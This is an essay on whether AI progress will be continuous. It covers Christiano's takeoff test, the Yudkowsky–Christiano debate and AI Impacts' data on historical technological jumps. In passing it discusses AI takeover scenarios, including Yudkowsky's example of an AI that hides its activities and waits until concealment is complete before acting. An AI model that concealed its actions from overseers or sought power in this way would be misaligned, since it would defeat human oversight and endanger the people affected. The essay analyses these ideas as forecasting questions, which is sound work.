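# Does the world change gradually? The case for continuity as a prior in forecasting AI

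## What does it mean to say that change is continuous?

The continuity prior is the assumption that technology and society will keep changing roughly along their existing trends, without a large jump. Forecasters who hold it assume continuity before they look at any particular case, and they want special evidence before they will predict a jump. The prior matters a lot in forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) because two much-discussed scenarios look like breaks with the past. In one, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months. In the other, a company, a government or an AI system gets so far ahead that it can suddenly seize power. Gradualists, who give the continuity prior heavy weight, think both are unlikely, or at least unlikely to happen without warning. Their critics think AI is just the sort of case where the assumption fails.

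In probability theory, a "prior" is how likely a person thinks something is before looking at the evidence about the particular case. Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:05 train will run more than ten minutes late. It ran that late on 8 of the last 200 working mornings. That gives a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened among comparable past cases, of 4%. The 200 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases the commuter has chosen to compare with tomorrow. Without other information, 4% is a sensible prior. Then the commuter hears that snow is coming. Snow fell on 16 of those mornings, and the train ran that late on 4 of the 16, so the estimate rises to 25%.

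One can describe that last step as updating a prior on new evidence or as swapping a broad reference class for a narrower one, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Much of the argument about AI follows this pattern. Gradualists put AI among inventions in general, where big leaps are rare, and critics reply that evidence specific to AI makes a leap more likely. But we don't have a large set of past AI revolutions to count. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, Scott Alexander (2022) uses an old term, "reference class tennis", for what tends to happen next. There are enough comparisons to support any answer, so one side says AI progress will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, and the other says it will be fast because the step from chimpanzees to humans was fast.

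### Trends and jumps

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of progress far above its past trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the research group AI Impacts measures the size of such a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess ratings, for instance, jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Identifying the old trend takes judgement, since two people can draw different lines through the same points. A discontinuity is robust if the new point falls outside any plausible extension of the trend.

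AI Impacts doesn't count the jump from zero that every measure makes when the first example appears, because it isn't interesting. The number of Xootr scooters in the world, for instance, went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is formally an infinite number of years of progress in one step.

Here are four invented measures, all starting at 100.

| Year | Straight line (+10 a year) | Exponential (+10% a year) | Accelerating towards a limit date (year 10) | Step (+10 a year, with an extra 100 in year 6) |
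|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 125 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 167 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 200 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 177 | 250 | 260 |
| 8 | 180 | 214 | 500 | 280 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 1,000 | 290 |

Only the step contains a discontinuity. On the earlier trend, the value in year 6 would have been 160, but it was 260. The extra 100 equals ten years of progress at the old pace, which then resumes. If the measure had instead grown by 20 a year from then on, there would also have been a bend, meaning a change in growth rate. A bend can occur with or without a discontinuity.

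The accelerating curve's value is 1,000 divided by the number of years left until year 10. An exponential's growth rate is constant, but this curve's growth rate rises in proportion to its value: 10% a year when the value is 100, 20% at 200, and 100% at 1,000. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and here each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Value doubles from | to | Time taken |
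|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 5 years |
| 200 | 400 | 2.5 years |
| 400 | 800 | 1.25 years |
| 800 | 1,600 | 7.5 months |
| 1,600 | 3,200 | under 4 months |

Suppose a value takes five years to grow from 100 to 200, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into ten years, and a week before the ten years are up, the value is above 50,000. Yet the value never jumps, because at a slightly earlier date it was always only slightly lower.

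Real quantities never reach infinity, because some resource runs out first, so a curve like this can at best describe growth before that point. People have misread such curves before. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict, in the 1900s, that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The shape still matters for AI because a feedback loop can produce it. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, which makes AI progress accelerate. AI Impacts points out that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would go only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference.

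### What continuity leaves open

Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the definition that fits most of this debate. Takeoff is continuous if powerful AI arrives on a path roughly in line with what one would have expected from past progress, and no single project "lunges forward" to build an AI much more competent than anything before it. Barnett prefers "continuous" to the older labels "slow" and "soft", arguing that calendar time matters less than whether one project can break the trend.

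Barnett's example of continuous but quick progress is image generation by GANs (generative adversarial networks, a way of training one neural network to make images that another cannot tell from real ones). In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces looked nearly like photographs. Each paper in between made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead. Barnett says high-definition GAN video in late 2019 would have been a discontinuity.

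Continuous change need not be predictable either. Suppose a forecaster in year 5 of the accelerating curve has seen the value double from 100 to 200 and assumes it will keep doubling every five years. They would expect about 350 in year 9, but the actual value is 1,000. The change was continuous, but the forecaster assumed the wrong kind of curve. Forecasters can also expect growth to level off too early. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve (slow start, fast middle, levelling off) to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72% of people. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Some jumps, however, are predictable, such as a change in a tax rate that a government announces a year ahead.

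Continuous change can still be dangerous. Barnett's example is the rifle. Rifles improved slightly each decade and sharpshooting gradually became more accurate, but countries that could manufacture rifles still had a large strategic advantage over those that could not. A person can therefore fully accept the continuity prior and still be frightened of AI. If continuity holds, it mainly provides precedent, because the dangerous system comes after slightly less dangerous ones that people have had some chance to study. How much they can study them depends on the speed of change, which continuity doesn't determine.

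### Continuous in what?

A change can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. Arguments about AI often involve three kinds of measure: how well systems do at defined tasks (technical performance), what happens to output, prices and jobs (economic effect), and who can impose their will on whom (political power).

Economic effects can lag far behind technical performance because inventions take time to spread through firms, households and institutions, a process called diffusion. Suppose a laboratory built a reliable self-driving car overnight. Driving ability would jump, but the economic effect would build over several years as regulators approved the cars and people replaced their old ones. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky uses this lag to argue against continuity. He says that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic,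 so designing it in an hour would gain little. On this view, AI could improve for years with little effect on economic statistics, until a system arrived that could get around the bureaucracy.

Smooth technical progress can also have sudden effects. Alexander gives a toy version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year but nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in some quantity causes a large change in outcome as the quantity passes a critical value. Yudkowsky's own example is an AI that has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but has reason to act once it can hide all of it.

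Political power is perhaps the measure most prone to threshold effects, because a contest usually has a winner and a small advantage may be enough to win. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) says that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thinks this is less likely.

The claim that AI will progress continuously is incomplete without a measure of progress. Two people who accept it may have different measures in mind and be making quite different forecasts.

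### AGI, takeoff and Christiano's test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, but definitions vary in strictness. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used the term for AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks, while Fisher and Severini require only that it match or surpass people across a range of tasks. A system could meet the looser standard years before the stricter one. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

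Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Even this term is defined by different measures. On its wiki, AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. It also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

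Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, replaced durations with a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Christiano adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a fast takeoff, AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful before weaker AI has transformed the economy. Whoever builds it then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone else.

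A takeoff that is "slow" by Christiano's test can still happen quickly. If the accelerating curve in the table were world output, it would double from 125 to 250 between years 2 and 6, before its first one-year doubling, from year 8 to year 9. That would make it a slow takeoff by his test, even though the four-year doubling would end only four years before the limit date. On Bostrom's scale, it would probably count as moderate.

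Conversely, the test can call progress "fast" even when it contains no jump. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might contribute little to output until just before it becomes transformative, however steadily the technology improves. In a reply to that post, a commenter who writes of the test as their own (so presumably Christiano) works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced almost nothing and the total was about 1, so with a little ordinary human growth, the four-year doubling comes just before the one-year doubling.

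If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes earlier, when AI goes from 50% to 200% of human output and the total goes from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total had grown by only about half. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, even though AI output grew at a constant exponential rate. The commenter thought reality would be slower than this model, partly because AI and people working together produce more than the sum of the two. But they had raised their probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of that probability on worlds close to the boundary. The test measures whether the economy gives a few years' warning, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure continuity in the technology.

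Yudkowsky accepts that the test separates the two sides. If an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he is happy to predict that no four-year doubling will come before it. But he objects to picturing a fast takeoff as very rapid economic growth. He expects output to stay near its trend until the world abruptly ends.

### The debate since 2008

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the first major debate on this question in late 2008, on the blog they then shared. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventions building on each other over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* summarized the opposing claim as saying that a small project's machine in a basement could become powerful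 enough to take over the world in, say, a weekend. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but that part of his case became much less relevant as machine learning advanced faster than brain uploading. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, restated the case for gradual change without that assumption. On the same day, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a collection of the arguments for a jump, remarking that the debate had so far been disappointing at changing anyone's mind. AI Impacts found none of those arguments convincing but called the question open.

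In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long online conversation and did not converge. Even so, Alexander reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. In the same month a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The dispute between these two outlooks has continued through 2026. It is partly the old dispute about whether progress comes in jumps and partly a dispute about how fast AI spreads through the economy, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent less time on.

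Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, think disagreements of this kind are fundamentally about history. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path innovation takes in the long run. They describe three possible paths for innovation. If obstacles to new ideas multiply faster than the ideas that overcome them, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays steady. If ideas multiply faster, each one makes the next easier to find and growth keeps accelerating.

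Fisher and Severini conclude that the answers to their three questions are beyond scientific proof. Their best evidence is the long quarrel between Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects runaway progress by the mid-2040s. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis's own research. Kurzweil reads it as exponential growth and Modis as the middle of an S-curve, and the two look much the same from inside the steep part of the curve. By Kurzweil's account, he and Modis differ only over how long the levelling off will take. Still, Fisher and Severini's conclusion seems too strong, because a view of history usually implies something that people can check, such as how often technologies have jumped or what share of Americans will end up online. Modis predicted that this share would be 72%, which turned out to be wrong.

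## Why would progress be gradual in the first place?

Gradualists appeal to the historical record, but they also have an argument about how people develop things. The argument matters because we can't tell from the record alone whether AI belongs with the past cases. If we know why progress has usually been gradual, we can check whether the same causes are at work in AI.

The best-known form of the argument for gradual progress comes from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. He concludes that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one, which will already transform the world. Premises 1 to 3 below make up this argument, and 4 and 5 are separate reasons to expect gradual progress.

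1. A slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make, so it becomes possible earlier.
2. If many people want the thing, one of them will make the worse version soon after it becomes possible.
3. The worse version is almost as valuable, so the better version has little left to add.
4. Important products combine many parts, and sudden improvements in single parts mostly average out.
5. New methods usually start out worse than the methods they replace and need work to catch up.

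Suppose a firm could release a phone battery that lasts 48 hours in 2030. Its rivals could probably release a 44-hour battery in 2029 and a 40-hour one in 2028, and customers would pay for each of these. The 2030 battery would then be a modest improvement on the 2029 one, even though it would last twice as long as the 24-hour battery of 2024.

### Is the worse version possible much earlier?

A worse version of an invention usually does come first, but the argument for gradual progress needs more than that. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky granted that almost any invention has a slightly worse predecessor if one looks hard enough. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it succeeded, the same pile of material was a reactor that could almost sustain one, but nobody could have learned much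 from that version or sold it.

So the gap between the worse version and a better one has to be long enough for people to build the worse one, use it and react to it. For batteries, cars and computer chips the gap is months or years, because a bit more effort makes them a bit better. The gap can be very short when a single missing step keeps something from working at all.

### Will somebody make it?

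Christiano argues that progress would be gradual because weaker systems would be profitable to build first. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it. Whoever did so would collect "6 months of absurd profits". By the same reasoning, if the final project costs $64 billion, somebody should have spent $32 billion six months before, $16 billion a year before and $4 billion two years before. For a world-changing system to appear without such predecessors, everybody would have had to pass up those profits.

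Competition also uses up the easy large gains. Yudkowsky offered the example of an AI system that starts working only after its makers learn about batch normalisation, a trick for making neural networks train reliably. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he thought it rarely happens to the best system in the world, whose makers already know the tricks. By the same logic, big jumps should be most common where few people have been trying. Christiano put AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a top professional at the board game Go in 2016, in this category. For years before that, individual programmers had written the leading Go programs.

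Yudkowsky answered that a field can look crowded while hardly anyone works on the part that matters. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's hardware was building a system like it. He said many advances come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for a valuable fact that people could know but few do. Christiano's argument seems to require that the path to AGI contain no large secrets, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 arrived, though they would have been worth a fortune.

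This is a serious objection to the second premise, and one of Christiano's own forecasts partly supports it. In the same conversation, he said Nvidia was selling its graphics chips at about ten times cost, and he expected rivals to erode that margin and Nvidia to fall behind other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year. Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world. Large profits evidently don't always attract effective competitors quickly. But a lasting lead is different from a jump, and Nvidia kept its lead by selling steadily better chips.

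### Is it almost as valuable?

The argument for gradual progress works for things like solar panels, because a panel that produces 95% as much electricity as the best one is worth roughly 95% as much. But a key with 95% of the right ridges doesn't open the door, so we need to know how many things are like keys and don't work until every part is right.

Yudkowsky thinks AI is often of little use until it works almost perfectly. In a later conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he called a self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations "economically almost worthless", but added that such cars would be very useful in a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic. That seems to me to support the case for gradual progress, because people who own a flawed product look for a setting where the flaws matter less. Robotaxi companies have since done a modest version of this by running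 driverless cars only in parts of certain cities that they have mapped in detail.

Law can also make value fall off steeply. Yudkowsky's example was e-gold, an early digital currency that got into legal trouble with the American authorities. A version that was 10% better would have been just as illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin, which regulators couldn't easily shut down. He thought much of the economy works this way, since regulation accounts for most of the cost of new medicines, aeroplanes and houses. Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for AI in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, power lines and data centres, and that it would be surprising if every country refused to build them. Here they disagreed more about regulation than about technology.

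### Why many parts make for smooth totals

Imagine a product made of 100 parts, each accounting for 1% of its cost. Every year, each part has a one in ten chance of a breakthrough that halves its cost. Each part improves in sudden jumps, but the cost of the whole product falls by about 5% in the first year, and in roughly three cases out of four the fall is between 3.5% and 6.5%. If the product had only one part, its cost would still fall by an average of 5% a year, but it would stay flat for years and then suddenly halve.

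Yudkowsky accepts this mechanism for world output, which he describes as the sum of more little things than almost anything else. An improvement in one stage of production also tends to run into a bottleneck at the next, but he sees this as another reason AI could improve for years without showing up in economic statistics.

The averaging also depends on how the parts combine. If a machine's performance is the sum of 20 equal, independent improvements, 19 of them give 95% of the performance. But if the machine needs all 20 to work at all, its performance stays at zero until the last one arrives, then jumps to its full level. The jumps also stop averaging out if one discovery improves every part at once.

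### Why new methods start out worse

In a post on patterns in major inventions, AI Impacts reports that the first version of an invention nearly always has little practical use. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a couple of tweets' worth of text and failed completely after three weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough of the drug to save the first patient.

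According to the post, inventors reach a milestone by sacrificing everything else. To get a First World War bomber across the ocean, its designers had to put range above all other qualities, including the ability to carry bombs. An inventor who insists on a practical machine from the start takes on a harder problem and will probably not be first. Theodore Maiman built the first laser while his competitors pursued designs with clearer uses that were much harder to get right.

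Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 1% a year, while a new one starts at 50 and improves by 15% a year. The new method overtakes in the sixth year, with a score of 116 against 106. The best available score therefore rises from 105 in year 5 to 116 in year 6, then grows by 15% a year. The trend bends sharply without a real jump, and anyone watching the new method had five years' notice. In the 2021 debate, Christiano said he expected AI to overtake human work in this way, one field after another, with a fairly rapid change in the rate of progress at each crossing. He thought whether there is a jump depends on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before.

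AI Impacts also found bends of this kind. The average speed of sailing ships across the Atlantic took about 300 years to double, and the speed of steamships then doubled in about 50. The greatest intensity of artificial light had been doubling about every ten years, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it has improved at a steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology. So a weak first version makes a jump less likely, but it may not leave people much time.

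The evidence for all this is informal. AI Impacts drew most of its examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible discontinuities, and it gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the post's four patterns is mostly wrong. It also names a clear exception, the first nuclear weapon, which worked well because the Manhattan Project was short of time and material and had to solve the practical problems before it tested anything.

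### Sharing the ideas without sharing the effect

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor can share nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 insights behind a powerful system need not have 95% of its ability, and an AI with 95% of its ability need not have even 10% of its effect on the world. No forerunner of Amazon, he points out, had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today. Nor did anyone launch a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, the aeroplane they first flew in 1903, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. (He makes the same point about chimpanzees and humans.)

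The examples show that we can't reliably infer shared effects from shared ideas, but I don't think they show that effects arrive suddenly. Amazon had no near-equal predecessor except its own slightly worse version of a year earlier, since it began as an online bookshop and took decades to reach its present size. Bitcoins were worth almost nothing at first, and the Flyer's longest flight on its first day lasted less than a minute. Christiano said of the Flyer that people had to make aeroplanes much better before they mattered, that aviation became an industry as they did so, and that this is closely related to why so few people were working on flight in 1903.

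His more general reply was that he had no strong view about precursors "containing 90% of the technology". He claims that whatever a world-changing system can do, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, even if they share no ideas with it. For a traveller who has to cross the Atlantic, an ocean liner is a worse version of an airliner. The 19 insights are therefore not a counterexample, because a machine that has 19 insights and does nothing is not a slightly worse version in this sense. But Christiano then has more to show, namely that for each important thing AI might do, something else will have come close to doing it beforehand, and no general fact about technology guarantees that.

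Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him. He said that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or "basically anything else", whereas Yudkowsky expected it to develop like the bomb. He regarded the bomb as the outer limit of what was plausible, but thought that even it partly fit the usual pattern. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. After a few more years and tens of billions more, nuclear weapons would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurdly large one. Yudkowsky had already remarked that one can surely draw some graph on which even the atomic bomb looks like business as usual. He had a point, because the explosive power of a single bomb and the destruction a whole arms budget can buy are different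 measures, and it is too easy to choose between them afterwards.

### Do gradualists just assume smoothness?

Yudkowsky also objected to the structure of *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano considers the reasons for expecting a jump one at a time, finds each inconclusive, and returns to gradual progress as the default. Yudkowsky called this a long filibuster. He asked what readers would make of an essay that treated a fast takeoff as the default and showed that each argument for a slow one might fail.

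Rebutting the arguments for a jump leaves people with whatever prior they started with, and that prior needs its own support. The premises above provide part of it, and the historical record of technologies provides the rest. Christiano insisted that gradualists had not cherry-picked their examples but had looked at all the technologies they could find. He asked Yudkowsky to name one, other than nuclear weapons, that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky was describing. Yudkowsky named the Wright Flyer again. He suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them, and that the real question was whether AGI would be more like an industry or a single innovation. Christiano accepted this framing. He thought that innovations start small and have become industries by the time they have a large impact.

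His other response was to ask for predictions. Yudkowsky had said that recent progress in AI caught gradualists unprepared, and Christiano thought nobody was entitled to say that without stating in advance what they expected instead. He forecast that Codex, a code-writing model OpenAI had released that summer, would quickly reach some level of income below $10 million a year and then roughly double it every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. They considered betting on whether the income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but each saw a problem. Slow adoption could hide a jump in ability, and competition could keep income well below the value of the product.

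Christiano then suggested a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that growth of that kind, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. But Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the world ended. (They did later find a question on which their probabilities differed, about AI and a mathematics contest.)

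A small calculation shows why Christiano pressed the point. Suppose he gives a 90% chance that some technology will stay on trend in a given year, and Yudkowsky gives 75%. Each year on trend multiplies the odds in favour of Christiano's view by 1.2, and five such years multiply them by about 2.5. If both say 90%, five years on trend leave the odds unchanged. Similarly, a surprise supports Yudkowsky's view only if he gave it a higher probability than Christiano did. But Yudkowsky's view could still be true without such evidence, since the two views predict much the same thing until AI crosses his threshold.

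### When the argument holds

Yudkowsky and Christiano each described conditions under which the other would be closer to the truth. Yudkowsky could imagine AGI being developed in a field that was already crowded and profitable, like chipmaking, where dozens of competitors add many small innovations and everybody knows what to work towards. He thought this would be unusual for a major technological development, and he expected disaster even then. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because the first project at the new scale would have no close predecessors. He also thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people held back from using AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

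In both of Christiano's cases, the money or the permission jumps rather than the technology. The argument for gradual progress is therefore strongest for an ability that many customers will pay for at every level of quality, in a field where spending grows steadily and several developers work on the same problem. Writing software fits that description well. The argument is much weaker for abilities that nobody sells or measures, that come as a side effect of other work, or that are useless until they are complete.

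## How often has a technology leapt ahead of its trend?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the price of books. The researchers wanted a base rate of jumps that AI forecasters could start from, and they wanted to know what sort of technology jumps.

### How the researchers picked their trends

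AI Impacts chose its cases from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, so they were not a random sample. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, people hoping to collect a bounty, and Google image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for measures that people care about and that had usable data. If told that fishing hooks suddenly became much stronger in 1997, for example, they might have looked for data on the hooks' strength, their cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. They left out measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

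AI Impacts looked mainly at technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

### Turning a jump into years

The researchers convert a jump into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtract the years that have passed since the previous figure. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early and counts as a 95-year discontinuity. Because of the subtraction, a technology that makes no progress for a century and then catches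 up with its trend all at once doesn't count as a discontinuity.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic illustrates the method. The record average speed of ocean liners rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of 106 knots. At that rate, liners would have taken about 360 years to gain the extra 80 knots. Nearly ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight counts as a jump of about 350 years ahead of the trend.

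The size of a jump depends on the curve used for the past trend. In the invented example, an increase of 2 units a year from a base of 600 is also growth of a third of a percent a year. If the old trend was exponential, it would have reached 800 in about 86 years, and the jump shrinks from 95 years to 81. The researchers treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and they generally didn't search for curves that fitted better.

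AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred "large". A researcher then judged whether each one was robust. The Eiffel Tower shows why they needed this test. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, and when the tower reached 300 metres in 1889, the record stood at 169. A straight line through the previous twelve thousand years of building makes the tower more than 9,000 years early. But that line rises by just over a centimetre a year, and nobody in 1889 had good reason to think buildings would follow it, so the researchers didn't count the jump as robust.

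Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in fast-moving fields. If a measure doubles every two years, it must grow 32-fold at once to get ten years ahead, and about a million billion-fold to get a century ahead. By contrast, the George Washington Bridge got more than a century ahead by less than doubling the longest span. The study's failure to find a ten-year jump in computer chess or image recognition is therefore weaker evidence for continuity than the same result for ships or bridges would be.

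### What the study found

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. The researchers found 88 of these and traced them to 63 events, since one event can affect several measures. Only 14 of the 88 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten.

| Year | Event | Measure | Change | Years ahead of trend |
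|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 14 to 455 knots | 2,085 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 455 to about 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
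| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 17 km to 42 km | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 564 m to 1,067 m | About 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight, compared with TNT | About 2 to 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 288 to about 10,000 knots | About 500 |
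| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 35 K to 93 K | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. But many of the trends run for centuries, so the average rate was only about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade and just under 10% in a century.

The 0.1% is also a rate for a single measure. The chance of a jump on at least one of fifty measures is higher, though probably not fifty times higher, because related measures tend to jump together. For example, four of the ten events came from the study's three measures of speed across the Atlantic.

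Large, robust jumps were rare, but they supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace came to think that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the researchers then found many where they weren't particularly looking.

### Jumps and bends

Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. When the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, took the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by an average of 16 mph a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 mph a year. The highest known temperature for superconductivity went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace infers that we should expect more fast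 progress after a discontinuity, but she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

Part of the link may come from the method. Suppose a measure has been rising by 1 unit a year and starts rising by 20. If historians have a figure only every five years, the first one after the change is up by 100 units, which counts as a 95-year discontinuity even though the measure never jumped. The Pyramid of Djoser may be an example. It was the first of five record-breaking pyramids that raised the height record for structures from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years, and Grace thinks the change in growth rate was the more basic event. Either way, the old trend is a poor guide to the years after a discontinuity.

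### New physics

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They released energy from inside the atomic nucleus, which holds far more than the chemical bonds that all earlier explosives relied on, so no improvement in chemistry could have closed the gap.

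Grace notes other features that may have made the jump larger. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so the mechanism itself has a threshold. By the time physicists realised that such a weapon was possible, it seems to have already been worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project then presumably spent far more than anyone ever had on explosives research.

The bomb looks much less exceptional when measured by cost. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than ordinary explosives, although it calls the evidence weak. That fits Christiano's claim that the bomb was not an absurdly large leap in destruction per dollar, whatever its effect on American power.

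The superconductors also involved a surprise in basic science. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists had thought the standard theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at 35 K, which shocked theorists but was only modestly ahead of an uneven trend. The large jump came a year later with a related material.

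New physics seems to bring jumps less often than these two cases might suggest. Grace looked through a list with about 70 comparable advances in basic science during the 20th century, and few of them seem to have given people a new ability straight away. The study's eight physics-related trends weren't especially prone to jumps either, and the energy of particle accelerators rose fairly smoothly throughout.

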